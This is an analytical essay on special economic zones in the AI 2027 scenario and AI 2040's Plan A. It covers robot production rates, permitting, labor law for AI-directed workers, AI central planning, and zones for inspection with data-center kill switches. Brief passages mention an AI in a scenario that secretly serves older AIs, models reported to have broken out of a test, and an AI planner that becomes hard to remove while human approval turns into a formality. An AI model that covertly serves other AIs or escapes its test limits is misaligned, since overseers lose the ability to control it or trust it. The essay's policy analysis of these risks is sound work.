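AI 2027's zones mostly build factories and robots, which have different bottlenecks from data centers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. It also made 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners.

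In AI 2027's race ending, robot production reaches a million a month at the end of 2028. Whether that is easy or extremely hard depends on what counts as a robot. The world already makes nearly three million wheeled robots a month, but if even half of AI 2027's million were humanoids, humanoid production would have to rise to about 375 times its 2025 level in three years.

Denain and Rivière looked at past surges in demand to estimate how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became very useful. The table gives the factor by which production grew each year, before and after each surge.

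| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 |

In the cases they considered most comparable, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase for robots would mean output doubling every 10 to 16 months for established types such as arms and drones, and every five to eight months for four-legged robots. AI 2027's doubling time of about a year is harder to achieve, though the figures look similar, because a robot economy that doubles must also double its steel. A country can double its tank output by taking steel and workers away from cars.

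The study also estimated that a new factory can open in 6 to 9 months in China if money is no object, but takes two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. If regulation explained the whole difference, waivers could save an American zone at least 15 months on each new factory. Denain and Rivière don't attribute the gap to regulation, though, and some of it probably comes from China's larger construction workforce and nearby suppliers.

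Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, without any special zone. AI 2027's robot boom begins with conversions like this, so waivers would probably save little time at that stage. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander likewise expects work to start in existing car factories, perhaps with small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit. The case for waivers is stronger once the converted plants are full and the AI moves on to building on empty land.

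Even then, the factories need parts. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one important type each year, and a humanoid needs six of them, so that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if no other machines used them. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise the output of reducers 10 to 30 times by 2030. Chinese manufacturers are already expanding aggressively, but an American waiver would not help a zone that was waiting for gears from China.

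Allowing for both factories and parts, the forecast treats production of 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year as plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. It assumes ordinary people manage the expansion and mostly leaves out robots that build other robots. It is therefore a useful baseline for AI 2027, but it doesn't refute a scenario in which superintelligences run everything.

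### Wartime conversion

AI 2027 cites American industry in the Second World War as its precedent for rapid conversion. Alexander gives the example of Willow Run, the Michigan plant where Ford built bombers at the government's request. Three years after the request, the plant was finishing a bomber every hour. Alexander attributes this speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories.

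He doesn't estimate how much each contributed, and they would be hard to separate. But relaxed rules aren't on his list, unless he means to include them in government support. In December 1941, Congress did loosen the rules for awarding military contracts, which let officials place orders without competitive bidding. There was no federal environmental study to waive, because NEPA dates from 1970. The government also added strict rules. It stopped civilian car production in early 1942 and rationed materials, so manufacturers had a huge customer and few other uses for their plants.

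Orders seem to explain much of the growth. Denain and Rivière note that production fell sharply as soon as demand disappeared. Money alone was not always enough. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, despite enormous government investment.

The wartime record can also support waivers. Ford didn't need many of the permits that a factory needs now, so a president who wanted to repeat the 1940s might have to remove rules to build under the same conditions. Removing them would help a zone match Willow Run's three years, but AI 2027 expects superintelligence to do the job in about one year.

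### Growth in real zones

UNCTAD found mixed results from real special economic zones, so they don't show that waiving rules reliably speeds up growth. In Shenzhen, the government also took charge of roads, water and electricity. An American zone that waived permits but left companies to wait four years for power would copy only part of Shenzhen's policy.

Even a zone that grows quickly may not add much to the national economy. Governments tend to choose promising locations, which might have grown anyway, and some companies move in from elsewhere in the country. If a robot maker closed a plant in Ohio to open one in a zone in Texas, the zone's output would rise but America's might not. In an arms race, only the increase in national output would matter.

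### If superintelligence removes the other delays

Supporters of the zones could accept all of this but reply that it describes today's economy, not one with a superintelligence. A superintelligence could design transformers that are easier to make, find substitutes for scarce gears, and coordinate thousands of suppliers. Regulations would then be the main remaining cause of delay. Kokotajlo's comparison of one year without the regulations to ten years with them seems to rest on this idea.

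The arithmetic does support it. In the last row of the table above, permits take 12 of the project's 36 months. If an AI made the building work five times as fast, the other 24 months would shrink to about five, and the project would take 17. Permits would then account for about 70 percent of the time, and waiving them would make the project three and a half times as fast.

But this assumes the AI speeds up everything except the permits. If AIs also handled the paperwork and cut permitting from 12 months to one, the project would take about six months, and a waiver would save only one month.

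It also assumes that the AI can speed up the ordinary companies that supply the zone with steel, gears and transformers. An American waiver couldn't apply to the foreign suppliers.

Some permitting steps can't be shortened much, however capable the AI is, because neighbors need time to read a proposal and object to it, and towns need time to vote. If everything else took weeks, these steps could well become the longest delay. Waiving them would mean building before the people nearby had a chance to refuse.

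## Labor rules and workers directed by AI

The zones in AI 2027 need human workers until the factories have made enough robots, so labor law, like permitting, could slow the zones down. The workers are highly paid recruits, and an AI instructs and watches them through phones, augmented-reality glasses and cameras. The scenario leaves out the rules on hours, safety, unions, surveillance and injuries that would normally apply to this work.

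### What ordinary American law would require

Factories can run around the clock without a waiver because federal law doesn't limit the hours an adult can work in them. It does generally require time-and-a-half pay after 40 hours a week. A worker who earned $100 an hour and worked 60 hours would get $7,000 instead of $6,000, which a zone with trillions of dollars of investment could easily afford. Overtime pay continued even during the Second World War, which AI 2027 uses as its precedent for fast conversion. In 1943, President Roosevelt ordered a 48-hour week in areas short of labor, and employers still paid the higher rate for the last eight hours.

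The zones also couldn't easily avoid labor law by calling their workers independent contractors. Courts decide who is an employee partly by how much the company controls the way the work is done. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-5 instructs people "in every detail of factory construction". That much control would be strong evidence that they are employees, even if they also own shares.

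Most private-sector employees have a legal right to form a union and to strike. A strike would be most effective in a zone's first months, when there are few robots and human labor limits production, but a government in an arms race would also be most tempted to forbid one then. American unions promised not to strike during the Second World War, but some coal miners did anyway, and Congress responded in 1943 by letting the president seize war plants where workers had stopped work. If officials wanted to waive any labor law for the zones, they would probably start with the right to strike.

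Employers can generally film a factory floor, but they can't spy on union organizing, which would be hard to avoid if an AI listened through every worker's phone. California and several other states also generally require the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it.

Liability for injuries would depend on who owned the factory. Suppose the AI mistakenly directs a worker to reach into a machine that is still switched on. State workers' compensation would normally pay the worker's medical bills and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the worker usually can't sue the employer, but can sue another company whose product caused the injury. In AI 2027, OpenBrain buys some car factories and works with the owners of others. An injured worker at a partner's factory might therefore be able to sue OpenBrain over the AI's mistake, but one at OpenBrain's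 own factory probably couldn't.

The employer would remain responsible for workplace safety, because an AI cannot be fined. But the maximum federal fine for a willful safety violation was $165,514 in 2025, which would be negligible for a company worth $10 trillion.

Workers also have a limited right to refuse a dangerous order. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court sided with two maintenance workers who had refused to walk on a wire screen that a colleague had fallen through to his death. The right covers a worker who reasonably fears death or serious injury and has no time to call an inspector. To use it, workers have to recognize the danger, which would be harder in a zone where the designs are generations ahead of anything they have seen. Someone assembling an unfamiliar machine may have to rely on the AI's assurance that it is safe.

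### Labor law in real zones

Governments have sometimes applied national labor law in full in their special economic zones, and sometimes modified it or replaced it with a separate law. In *Labour Rights in Special Economic Zones*, Cotula and Mouan (2021) compared Bangladesh, Kenya and Ethiopia and found that all three had moved toward ordinary labor law or something close to it. National law also applies in most countries with export processing zones (zones for factories that sell abroad), such as Singapore, according to ITCILO's *Employment, labour relations and working conditions in EPZs*. ITCILO is the training center of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards.

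Bangladesh still has a separate labor law for its export zones. Its 1980 zone act let the government exempt the zones from labor laws, and the current rules are in the Bangladesh Gazette's *The Bangladesh EPZ Labour Act, 2019* (2021). More than half a million people work under that act, which lets them form workers' welfare associations but not trade unions. The labor lawyer Nasim writes in *A Game Changer?* that these associations fall short of two ILO conventions that Bangladesh has ratified.

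The act also makes it hard to strike. Cotula and Mouan, citing press reports, say that 20 percent of workers must support forming an association and two thirds must support a strike. In a factory with 3,000 workers, that would be 600 and 2,000 people. Outside the zones, 300 members are now enough to register a full trade union in a factory of that size, because Parliament amended the main labor act in April 2026.

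Those amendments also let workers refuse hazardous tasks without retaliation, but didn't change the separate act for the zones. The Daily Star's *Labour ordinance to be enacted soon* reports that the zone authority has signed a two-year agreement with the ILO to bring its act into line. *Bangladesh's roadmap is stalling*, from the global union federation IndustriALL, calls the reform of the zones slow and insufficient.

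Kenya's national labor law applies in its zones, and its constitution guarantees the right to join a union. But some zone workers have reportedly been unable to join one, and employers lobbied for an exemption from the minimum wage. Ethiopia's zone law also explicitly applies ordinary labor law, but the country has no statutory minimum wage for private companies. One estimate that Cotula and Mouan cite puts starting pay for its garment workers at less than $25 a month.

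Workers can therefore lose much of their protection without any waiver if the government doesn't enforce the law. Similar abuses also happen outside the zones, and zone wages are sometimes higher than wages elsewhere, so it is hard to tell how much the zones themselves are to blame. The restrictions on unions and the weak enforcement are more relevant to AI 2027 than low pay is, because companies in that scenario offer enormous salaries to compete for workers.

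In Bangladesh, the agencies that promote the zones also handle labor matters there, which gives them a conflict of interest when a safety rule would slow production. The 2019 act appears to help by also letting in national factory inspectors. The conflict could be worse in an AI-run zone, because the AI responsible for output would also control the camera footage and injury records. Inspectors would need a way to check both without relying on that AI.

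### Labor terms for American data centers

Executive Order 14318 neither sets labor standards for data center builders nor waives wage, safety or union law for them. The EPA and Army Corps changes that followed it concern pollution and wetlands.

President Biden's Order 14141, which Trump's order revoked, did address labor. Under *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), companies that wanted to lease a federal site would have submitted a plan for high labor standards. Officials would have considered whether each company planned to pay prevailing wages (the usual local rates for each trade), hire registered apprentices, and reach an agreement with unions before construction started. They would also have considered its plan for "labor-related risks" from AI.

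But labor standards were only one of 16 criteria for choosing tenants, and officials could disregard any criterion they didn't think would promote national defense, national security or the public interest. A company with a mediocre labor plan could still have won a site if the rest of its proposal was good. The order also listed ten lease terms, on subjects such as clean power, security and American-made chips, but none set wages or working conditions. Data Center Frontier therefore made high labor standards sound firmer than they were when it listed them among the order's conditions.

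The July 2025 revocation removed an incentive to treat workers well but did not remove a wage floor. It seems to have come before any company had signed a lease under the revoked order. Trump had made a broader change in March 2025 by revoking the order behind a $17.75 minimum wage for many federal contractors. That change wasn't aimed at data centers, whose electricians and pipefitters usually earn far more.

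The Davis-Bacon Act requires prevailing wages on federal construction contracts worth more than $2,000, but it probably doesn't cover a data center that a company builds with its own money on leased federal land. In 2016, the D.C. Circuit held that the act didn't apply to CityCenterDC, a private complex of shops, offices and homes on land leased from the District of Columbia. The District wasn't a party to the construction contracts, and the court didn't consider the complex a public work.

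The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* specified that applicants would pay for everything at Oak Ridge, so a data center there would probably have been in the same position. That could change if a project received federal money under a law that requires prevailing wages, or if the Army had its tenant build something for the base itself.

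Workplace safety law applies to private employers on federal land unless another federal agency regulates the same hazards, as the Energy Department does for many of its contractors. The Secretary of Labor can grant exemptions to avoid serious harm to national defense, but an exemption can last more than six months only if affected workers have been notified and offered a hearing. A zone could seek an exemption, but officials would have to explain how safety requirements, such as guardrails and lockout switches, seriously harm national defense.

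### Evidence on management by software

Forethought guesses that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work. It multiplies three rough estimates:

- Individual workers become about twice as productive.
- Better organization makes companies about three times as productive.
- Office workers who have lost their jobs to AI double the number of people doing manual work.

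The gains multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The last doubling comes from having more workers rather than from better instructions. Only the first gain depends mainly on watching each person. If a law banned constant filming and eliminated that gain, output could still rise about sixfold on these figures, although managers would have less data for improving the factory as a whole.

Forethought's first two estimates come from the gaps between average and top performers. The best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best companies produce about three times as much as the average company. An AI may not be able to close these gaps by giving advice, because a great welder has steady hands as well as knowledge, and a top company may have better machines than its competitors.

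Studies of real workplaces have found smaller gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant gradually, which let them compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could ignore. It raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and by about 30 percent among the less skilled and less experienced. This supports Forethought's idea that AI can bring ordinary workers closer to the best ones. But 15 percent is far less than a doubling, and customer support is very different from factory construction. The assistant was also far weaker than current AI, let alone a superintelligence.

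A 2015 test in a Dutch warehouse is closer to the scenario. The logistics company DHL gave ten workers smart glasses that showed them which items to collect and where to put them, and reported that they worked 25 percent more efficiently. The test lasted only three weeks and DHL was judging its own project, so the result is weak evidence of how people would perform after a year of wearing the glasses.

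Monitoring alone seems to improve performance much less. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers and found no sign that electronic monitoring improved performance. It was associated with slightly more stress. Most of these systems measured people's work without telling them how to do it better, which the AI in the zones would do.

The best-known evidence on injuries comes from Amazon, which uses software to set and track the pace of warehouse work. A Senate committee investigation led by Bernie Sanders (2024) found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also described an internal Amazon study that linked faster work to more injuries. Amazon disputed the findings and said the internal study was flawed. The comparison between warehouses can't separate the effect of the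 software from that of the pace managers chose, but it suggests a danger for the zones, where the AI's main task is to build as fast as possible. Cameras in the zones could also prevent accidents if the AI used them to stop people before they made a dangerous mistake.

US law on AI systems that direct workers is mostly ordinary employment law plus some state rules. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse operators to tell workers their quotas and has prohibited quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or following safety rules. In 2024, the state fined Amazon $5.9 million under this law. New York and several other states have similar laws, but these laws cover warehouses, so they generally would not apply to a robot factory.

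Broader rules have made less progress. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. The state's privacy regulator has adopted weaker rules, which from January 2027 require many companies to give notice when software makes important decisions about workers. In a 2022 memo, the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel proposed treating some intrusive monitoring as a presumed violation of the right to organize, but her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. An AI that directed every movement in a factory would therefore face few rules written for such systems, and a government might not need to waive any.

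### An AI as planner

In AI 2027's zones, an AI also decides what the factories should make and where materials should go. The main argument for this is coordination, since a human manager can't follow thousands of deliveries at once, whereas the AI can call every supplier, notice that a part will be late, and give the crew something else to do. To show how much room there is for improvement, the AI Futures Project cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remark that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the usual time. It takes the figure with "a massive grain of salt", and one fast project with a very rich owner doesn't tell us much about a whole economy.

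The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people who know things about particular places or machines that no central office can collect. Prices let them coordinate anyway. When tin is scarce, for example, its price rises and its users economize without needing to know the cause.

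An AI with cameras on every worker and contact with every supplier could collect far more of this knowledge than any planning office. It could also still learn from prices, because the zones trade with the ordinary economy. But suppliers might exaggerate their costs or hide their stocks to get a better deal, and cameras can't show how strongly people outside the zones prefer houses to robots. Hayek's objection is therefore weaker against an AI that runs a network of factories with a definite goal than against one that plans a whole economy.

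Accountability is a bigger problem. The government can fire or prosecute a human director who poisons a river or builds the wrong weapons. But if an AI made the plan, the officials who approved it might truthfully say they didn't understand it.

AI 2027's slowdown ending includes a version of this dispute, though about the government's AI in general. During the 2028 election, voters ask who controls it. The opposition candidate wants Congress to take control from the small committee that oversees it, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow. This reply applies the arms-race argument to democratic oversight.

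Dependence could make the AI planner hard to remove. In the race ending, officials use Agent-5 for hours every day, and the AI Futures Project compares losing it to working without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. A factory would be even more dependent. If nobody understood the machines well enough to run them, switching off the AI would stop production, and a government that feared China would be very reluctant to do that. The zone could reduce the problem by training human engineers and keeping manuals they could follow, but this would take time that the arms race supposedly doesn't allow.

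It would also be hard to separate managing factories from governing a country. An AI that runs one assembly line is completing a task, even if people's lives depend on it. An AI that decides what a national network of factories will produce, including how many weapons, is much closer to governing. A zone could move from one to the other without a vote as the AI took over more factories. Requiring human approval for big decisions might not prevent this, since Agent-5 still needs that approval in mid-2028 and the authorities almost always give it.

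## Zones used to monitor and limit AI industry

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses special economic zones to restrict AI-run industry rather than deregulate it. The United States and China confine this industry to the zones so that each can inspect the other's factories and neither can expand too quickly. The plan is a recommendation written as a story, not a forecast. The American government makes the choices the authors want, while other governments behave as the authors expect they would.

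In this scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, and most other countries join them in a group called the Consortium. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, rather than in 2030 as it would have without a deal.

### The limits on robots and chips

The agreement begins with AI chips. Countries declare where their chips are, and foreign inspectors check the data centers. By 2032, robots are spreading quickly too, and the Consortium applies similar controls to factories:

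1. Each country confines its AI-enabled industry to special economic zones.
2. The zones accept "similar transparency and monitoring schemes as the datacenters".
3. Production of robots and computing power may grow no more than fourfold a year, and each country gets a share of the total.
4. Companies need permits for their robots and computing power. Governments auction the permits, and companies can trade them.

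Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes the computing half of this as an international cap-and-trade system, which is how some governments limit pollution.

Plan A allows AI-run industry only inside the zones. This makes inspection easier, because inspectors can count the robots there and any large AI-run factory elsewhere is a violation. The zones in AI 2027, by contrast, exempt builders from the usual rules. Plan A does not require governments to waive emission limits or labor law in its zones.

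Another benefit, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), is that nobody will find a 200-story nano-assembly plant in their backyard. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, treats this as a bonus, but it might matter a lot to the American towns that have been voting against data centers.

In 2032, the United States may have 80 million robots and as much computing power as 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. The fortified Chinese zone in AI 2027 has the equivalent of about two million H100s. Companies' demand for robots is so high that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

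A robot that worked around the clock would earn back the price of its permit in a year if its work was worth about $23 an hour more than its other costs. A company that expected to keep the robot for five years should be willing to pay much more, so the price looks rather low. It might still be right, because companies would expect permits to get cheaper as the cap quadruples every year.

The permit auctions fund a citizen's dividend, according to Buteau in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, puts the dividend at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032. If the number of robots quadrupled that year, 60 million of the 80 million robot permits would be new, and selling them would raise $12 trillion. That is about enough to pay the dividend to 270 million adults, before counting any revenue from computing permits.

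### How fast the limited economy would grow

Growing fourfold in a year means doubling twice, so the doubling time is six months. For a yearly growth factor g, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

| What is growing | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and computing production at the cap | 4 | 6 months |
| The zones' economy in AI 2027 | About 3 | 7 to 8 months |
| US economy in Plan A, 2033 | About 1.85 | 13 to 14 months |
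| US economy in Plan A, 2032 | About 1.5 | 20 to 21 months |
| World economy now | About 1.035 | About 20 years |

Plan A's cap lets robot production grow slightly faster than the zones' economy does in AI 2027, where nobody is trying to limit growth. The comparison is imperfect because an economy includes much more than robots, but Plan A's limits clearly leave room for a boom. If the US robot total continued to quadruple, it would reach 320 million in 2033, or nearly one for every American.

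In August, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that countries would want limits such as "only one doubling per year". Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give the same figure in their summary of his July interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. He was talking about growth of the whole economy, which probably explains why the figure differs from the fourfold cap.

The cap might also restrict nothing. At the rates Denain and Rivière estimated for robotic arms and drones, output would grow only 1.7 to 2.3 times a year even in a surge of demand. If industry could grow no faster, robot permits would be almost free and would pay for very little of the dividend. Robots that build other robots might well exceed those rates by 2032, but James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that even 50 percent growth in a year is realistic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and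 Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that the plan's growth forecasts are probably too optimistic, though he thinks the plan would still work if the economic effects were much smaller.

### How inspection reverses the security argument

Alexander explains the zones with an example in which the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. After ten years, America's economy would be about nine times as large relative to China's as at the start, since (2.5/2)^10 is 9.3, and America could easily crush its rival. The ratio would almost double in the first three years and keep growing, unlike the gap from a single delay.

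In AI 2027, fear of a rival country leads governments to remove rules, while in Plan A it leads them to accept rules because the same limits apply to the rival. For example, if both countries' robot totals quadruple every year, the ratio between them stays the same.

The cap also weakens the case for waiving other regulations. Once robot permits are the main constraint, a country that skips environmental reviews still can't have more robots than its share allows. Companies could instead apply for air permits early and reach the same total with emission limits in force, so the delay from reviews would no longer put the country behind China.

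For this to work, each government has to know that the other is complying. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country under Plan A would regulate its own companies and the others would verify what they were doing, without a global regulator. In the earlier two-state game, this verification would make each state more confident that its rival was keeping its rules. Plan A is also very different from the peace deal in AI 2027's race ending, which relies on an AI that secretly serves the older AIs.

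Inspectors would need to detect violations quickly. If a country secretly let its number of robots grow eightfold a year instead of fourfold, it would have 6 percent more robots than the agreement allowed after one month and 41 percent more after six. Monthly inspections could catch the cheating before it mattered much, provided the inspectors could find the extra robots.

Hidden robot production is probably harder to find than hidden chips. Only a few factories in the world make advanced AI chips, and the AI Futures Project expects no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power to stay hidden after the first year of the deal. Many more companies can build some kind of robot, and a hundred small workshops might escape notice even though a factory making millions of robots would be hard to hide.

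Alexander also wants the monitoring to stop people from using advanced biology to make weapons. Inspectors would have to see what the laboratories were making, because counting robots wouldn't reveal weapons work. Companies would then worry about foreign governments learning their trade secrets.

### Dividing the robots and defining them

According to Hamamoto, the plan gives the United States 35 percent of the world's robots and computing power, China 20 percent, and everyone else 45 percent. If that split applied in 2032, when the United States has 80 million robots, China would have about 46 million and the world about 229 million.

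There is no obvious reason to choose those shares. Dividing the same total by population would give the United States about 9 million robots and China about 39 million. Basing the shares on how many robots each country already had would also favor China, so the United States would object. The plan seems to offer China a trade in which it accepts fewer robots than the United States, but its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 8 percent before the deal to 20 percent.

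China might refuse the deal. Alexander thinks it would see an enforced tie as an improvement because it is currently losing the race, but a 35-to-20 ratio isn't a tie. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the objection that China might accept equality but not permanent American superiority, while America would insist on staying ahead. He agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find, but replies that both countries have so much to gain that they may find them anyway, as has happened with other agreements that looked impossible.

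The negotiators would also have to define "robot." A definition that included robot vacuum cleaners would be too broad, since nobody would pay $200,000 for permission to own one. But if the cap covered only humanoids, companies could avoid it by putting robotic arms on wheels. Any definition would favor the country whose factories relied more on the excluded machines.

The geographic limit has a similar problem, because it is unclear what "AI-enabled industry" includes. An old car plant in Ohio that uses AI to schedule deliveries presumably shouldn't have to move. Yet in the plan, AIs and robots do about 85 percent of all work by value in 2035, up from 20 percent in 2032, so an exemption for ordinary businesses could soon cover much of the economy. Many robots would also have to leave the zones to be useful. Kokotajlo expects large numbers of them to build new apartment buildings, and inspectors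 would have to track them there.

These disputes could delay the more urgent agreement on AI. The governments could avoid this by signing that agreement first and negotiating the robot cap a year or two later, when there would still be fairly few robots.

### If the agreement breaks down

Plan A includes a threat as well as inspections. If the deal collapses, each country should be able to destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal began. The United States therefore builds its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. The data centers also have kill switches.

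Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that destroying data centers wouldn't be enough to keep the AI race from resuming. A country that still had its chip factories could soon replace the chips, and a country with billions of robots could soon rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore also puts the factories and robots in zones that the rival could easily destroy. By the mid-2030s, these zones would contain most of the physical economy. A president who caught China cheating would have to either wreck both economies or let the race resume, and Davidson doubts that leaders would wreck them.

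In AI 2027, the zones attract trillions of dollars from Wall Street, but investors would presumably be more cautious about a factory if the government had chosen its location partly because China could destroy it.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the threat is a fail-safe and that the plan could do without it, though at greater risk. He thinks countries would carry out the threat only if they already feared an attack, and that destroying machines that both sides had agreed to make vulnerable would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at ordinary data centers. That may be true, but it doesn't fully answer Davidson, because the threat prevents cheating only if each side believes the other would carry it out.

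The generous growth limits make a breakdown more dangerous because governments would have little time to react. Davidson calculates that the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. He cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled jump to superintelligence about five times as fast. At that rate, a jump that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. Kokotajlo himself guesses that each tenfold increase makes the jump about three times as fast, in which case it would take five or six weeks.

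A stricter deal would allow less of this buildup. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until it can be developed safely, potentially for decades. Alexander responds to such proposals that arms-control agreements tend not to last that long. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, so he thinks governments should aim to get what they need from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

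### Whether governments would agree

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that governments may reject a plan even if they can verify it. He says Plan A assumes an alarmed president who can quickly compel AI companies to comply, negotiate inspections with China, and commit the country for a decade. An American president would almost certainly need an act of Congress to ban AI-run factories outside the zones and to auction the right to own a robot. Using federal land would help a little, because the government could require inspections as a condition of a lease, as the Army now requires its tenants to provide backup power. But it couldn't use a lease to close a factory on private land.

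Ramez Naam calls the plan's restrictions profoundly authoritarian. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that free countries already restrict a great deal, and that the plan should be compared with a superintelligence nobody controls. He thinks people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, because they would be accepting its drawbacks for no benefit.

The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the agreement because it makes everyone's activities visible but lets countries decide what to prohibit according to their bargaining power. A cap on robots set that way could change whenever one country became strong enough to demand a larger share.

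Plan A's proponents don't expect governments to adopt it. Rodriguez and Cox report a probability of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it, while Hamamoto found a range of 3 to 15 percent in one of the plan's supplements. Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 15 to 18 percent after OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July. Zones with a robot cap must be less likely than any of these figures, since governments could make a similar deal without them. Kokotajlo argues that a good policy is worth recommending even to an audience that probably won't listen.

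He has changed his mind about the order, and told Lawfare that the United States should probably regulate its own AI companies first, which would make a deal with China more likely. Regulating first would be harder with factories. Limits on American AI companies could also slow Chinese ones, which learn from them, but a cap on American robots would do little to slow China's factories. Until China accepted a cap too, officials could still argue that the limits were letting a rival get ahead.
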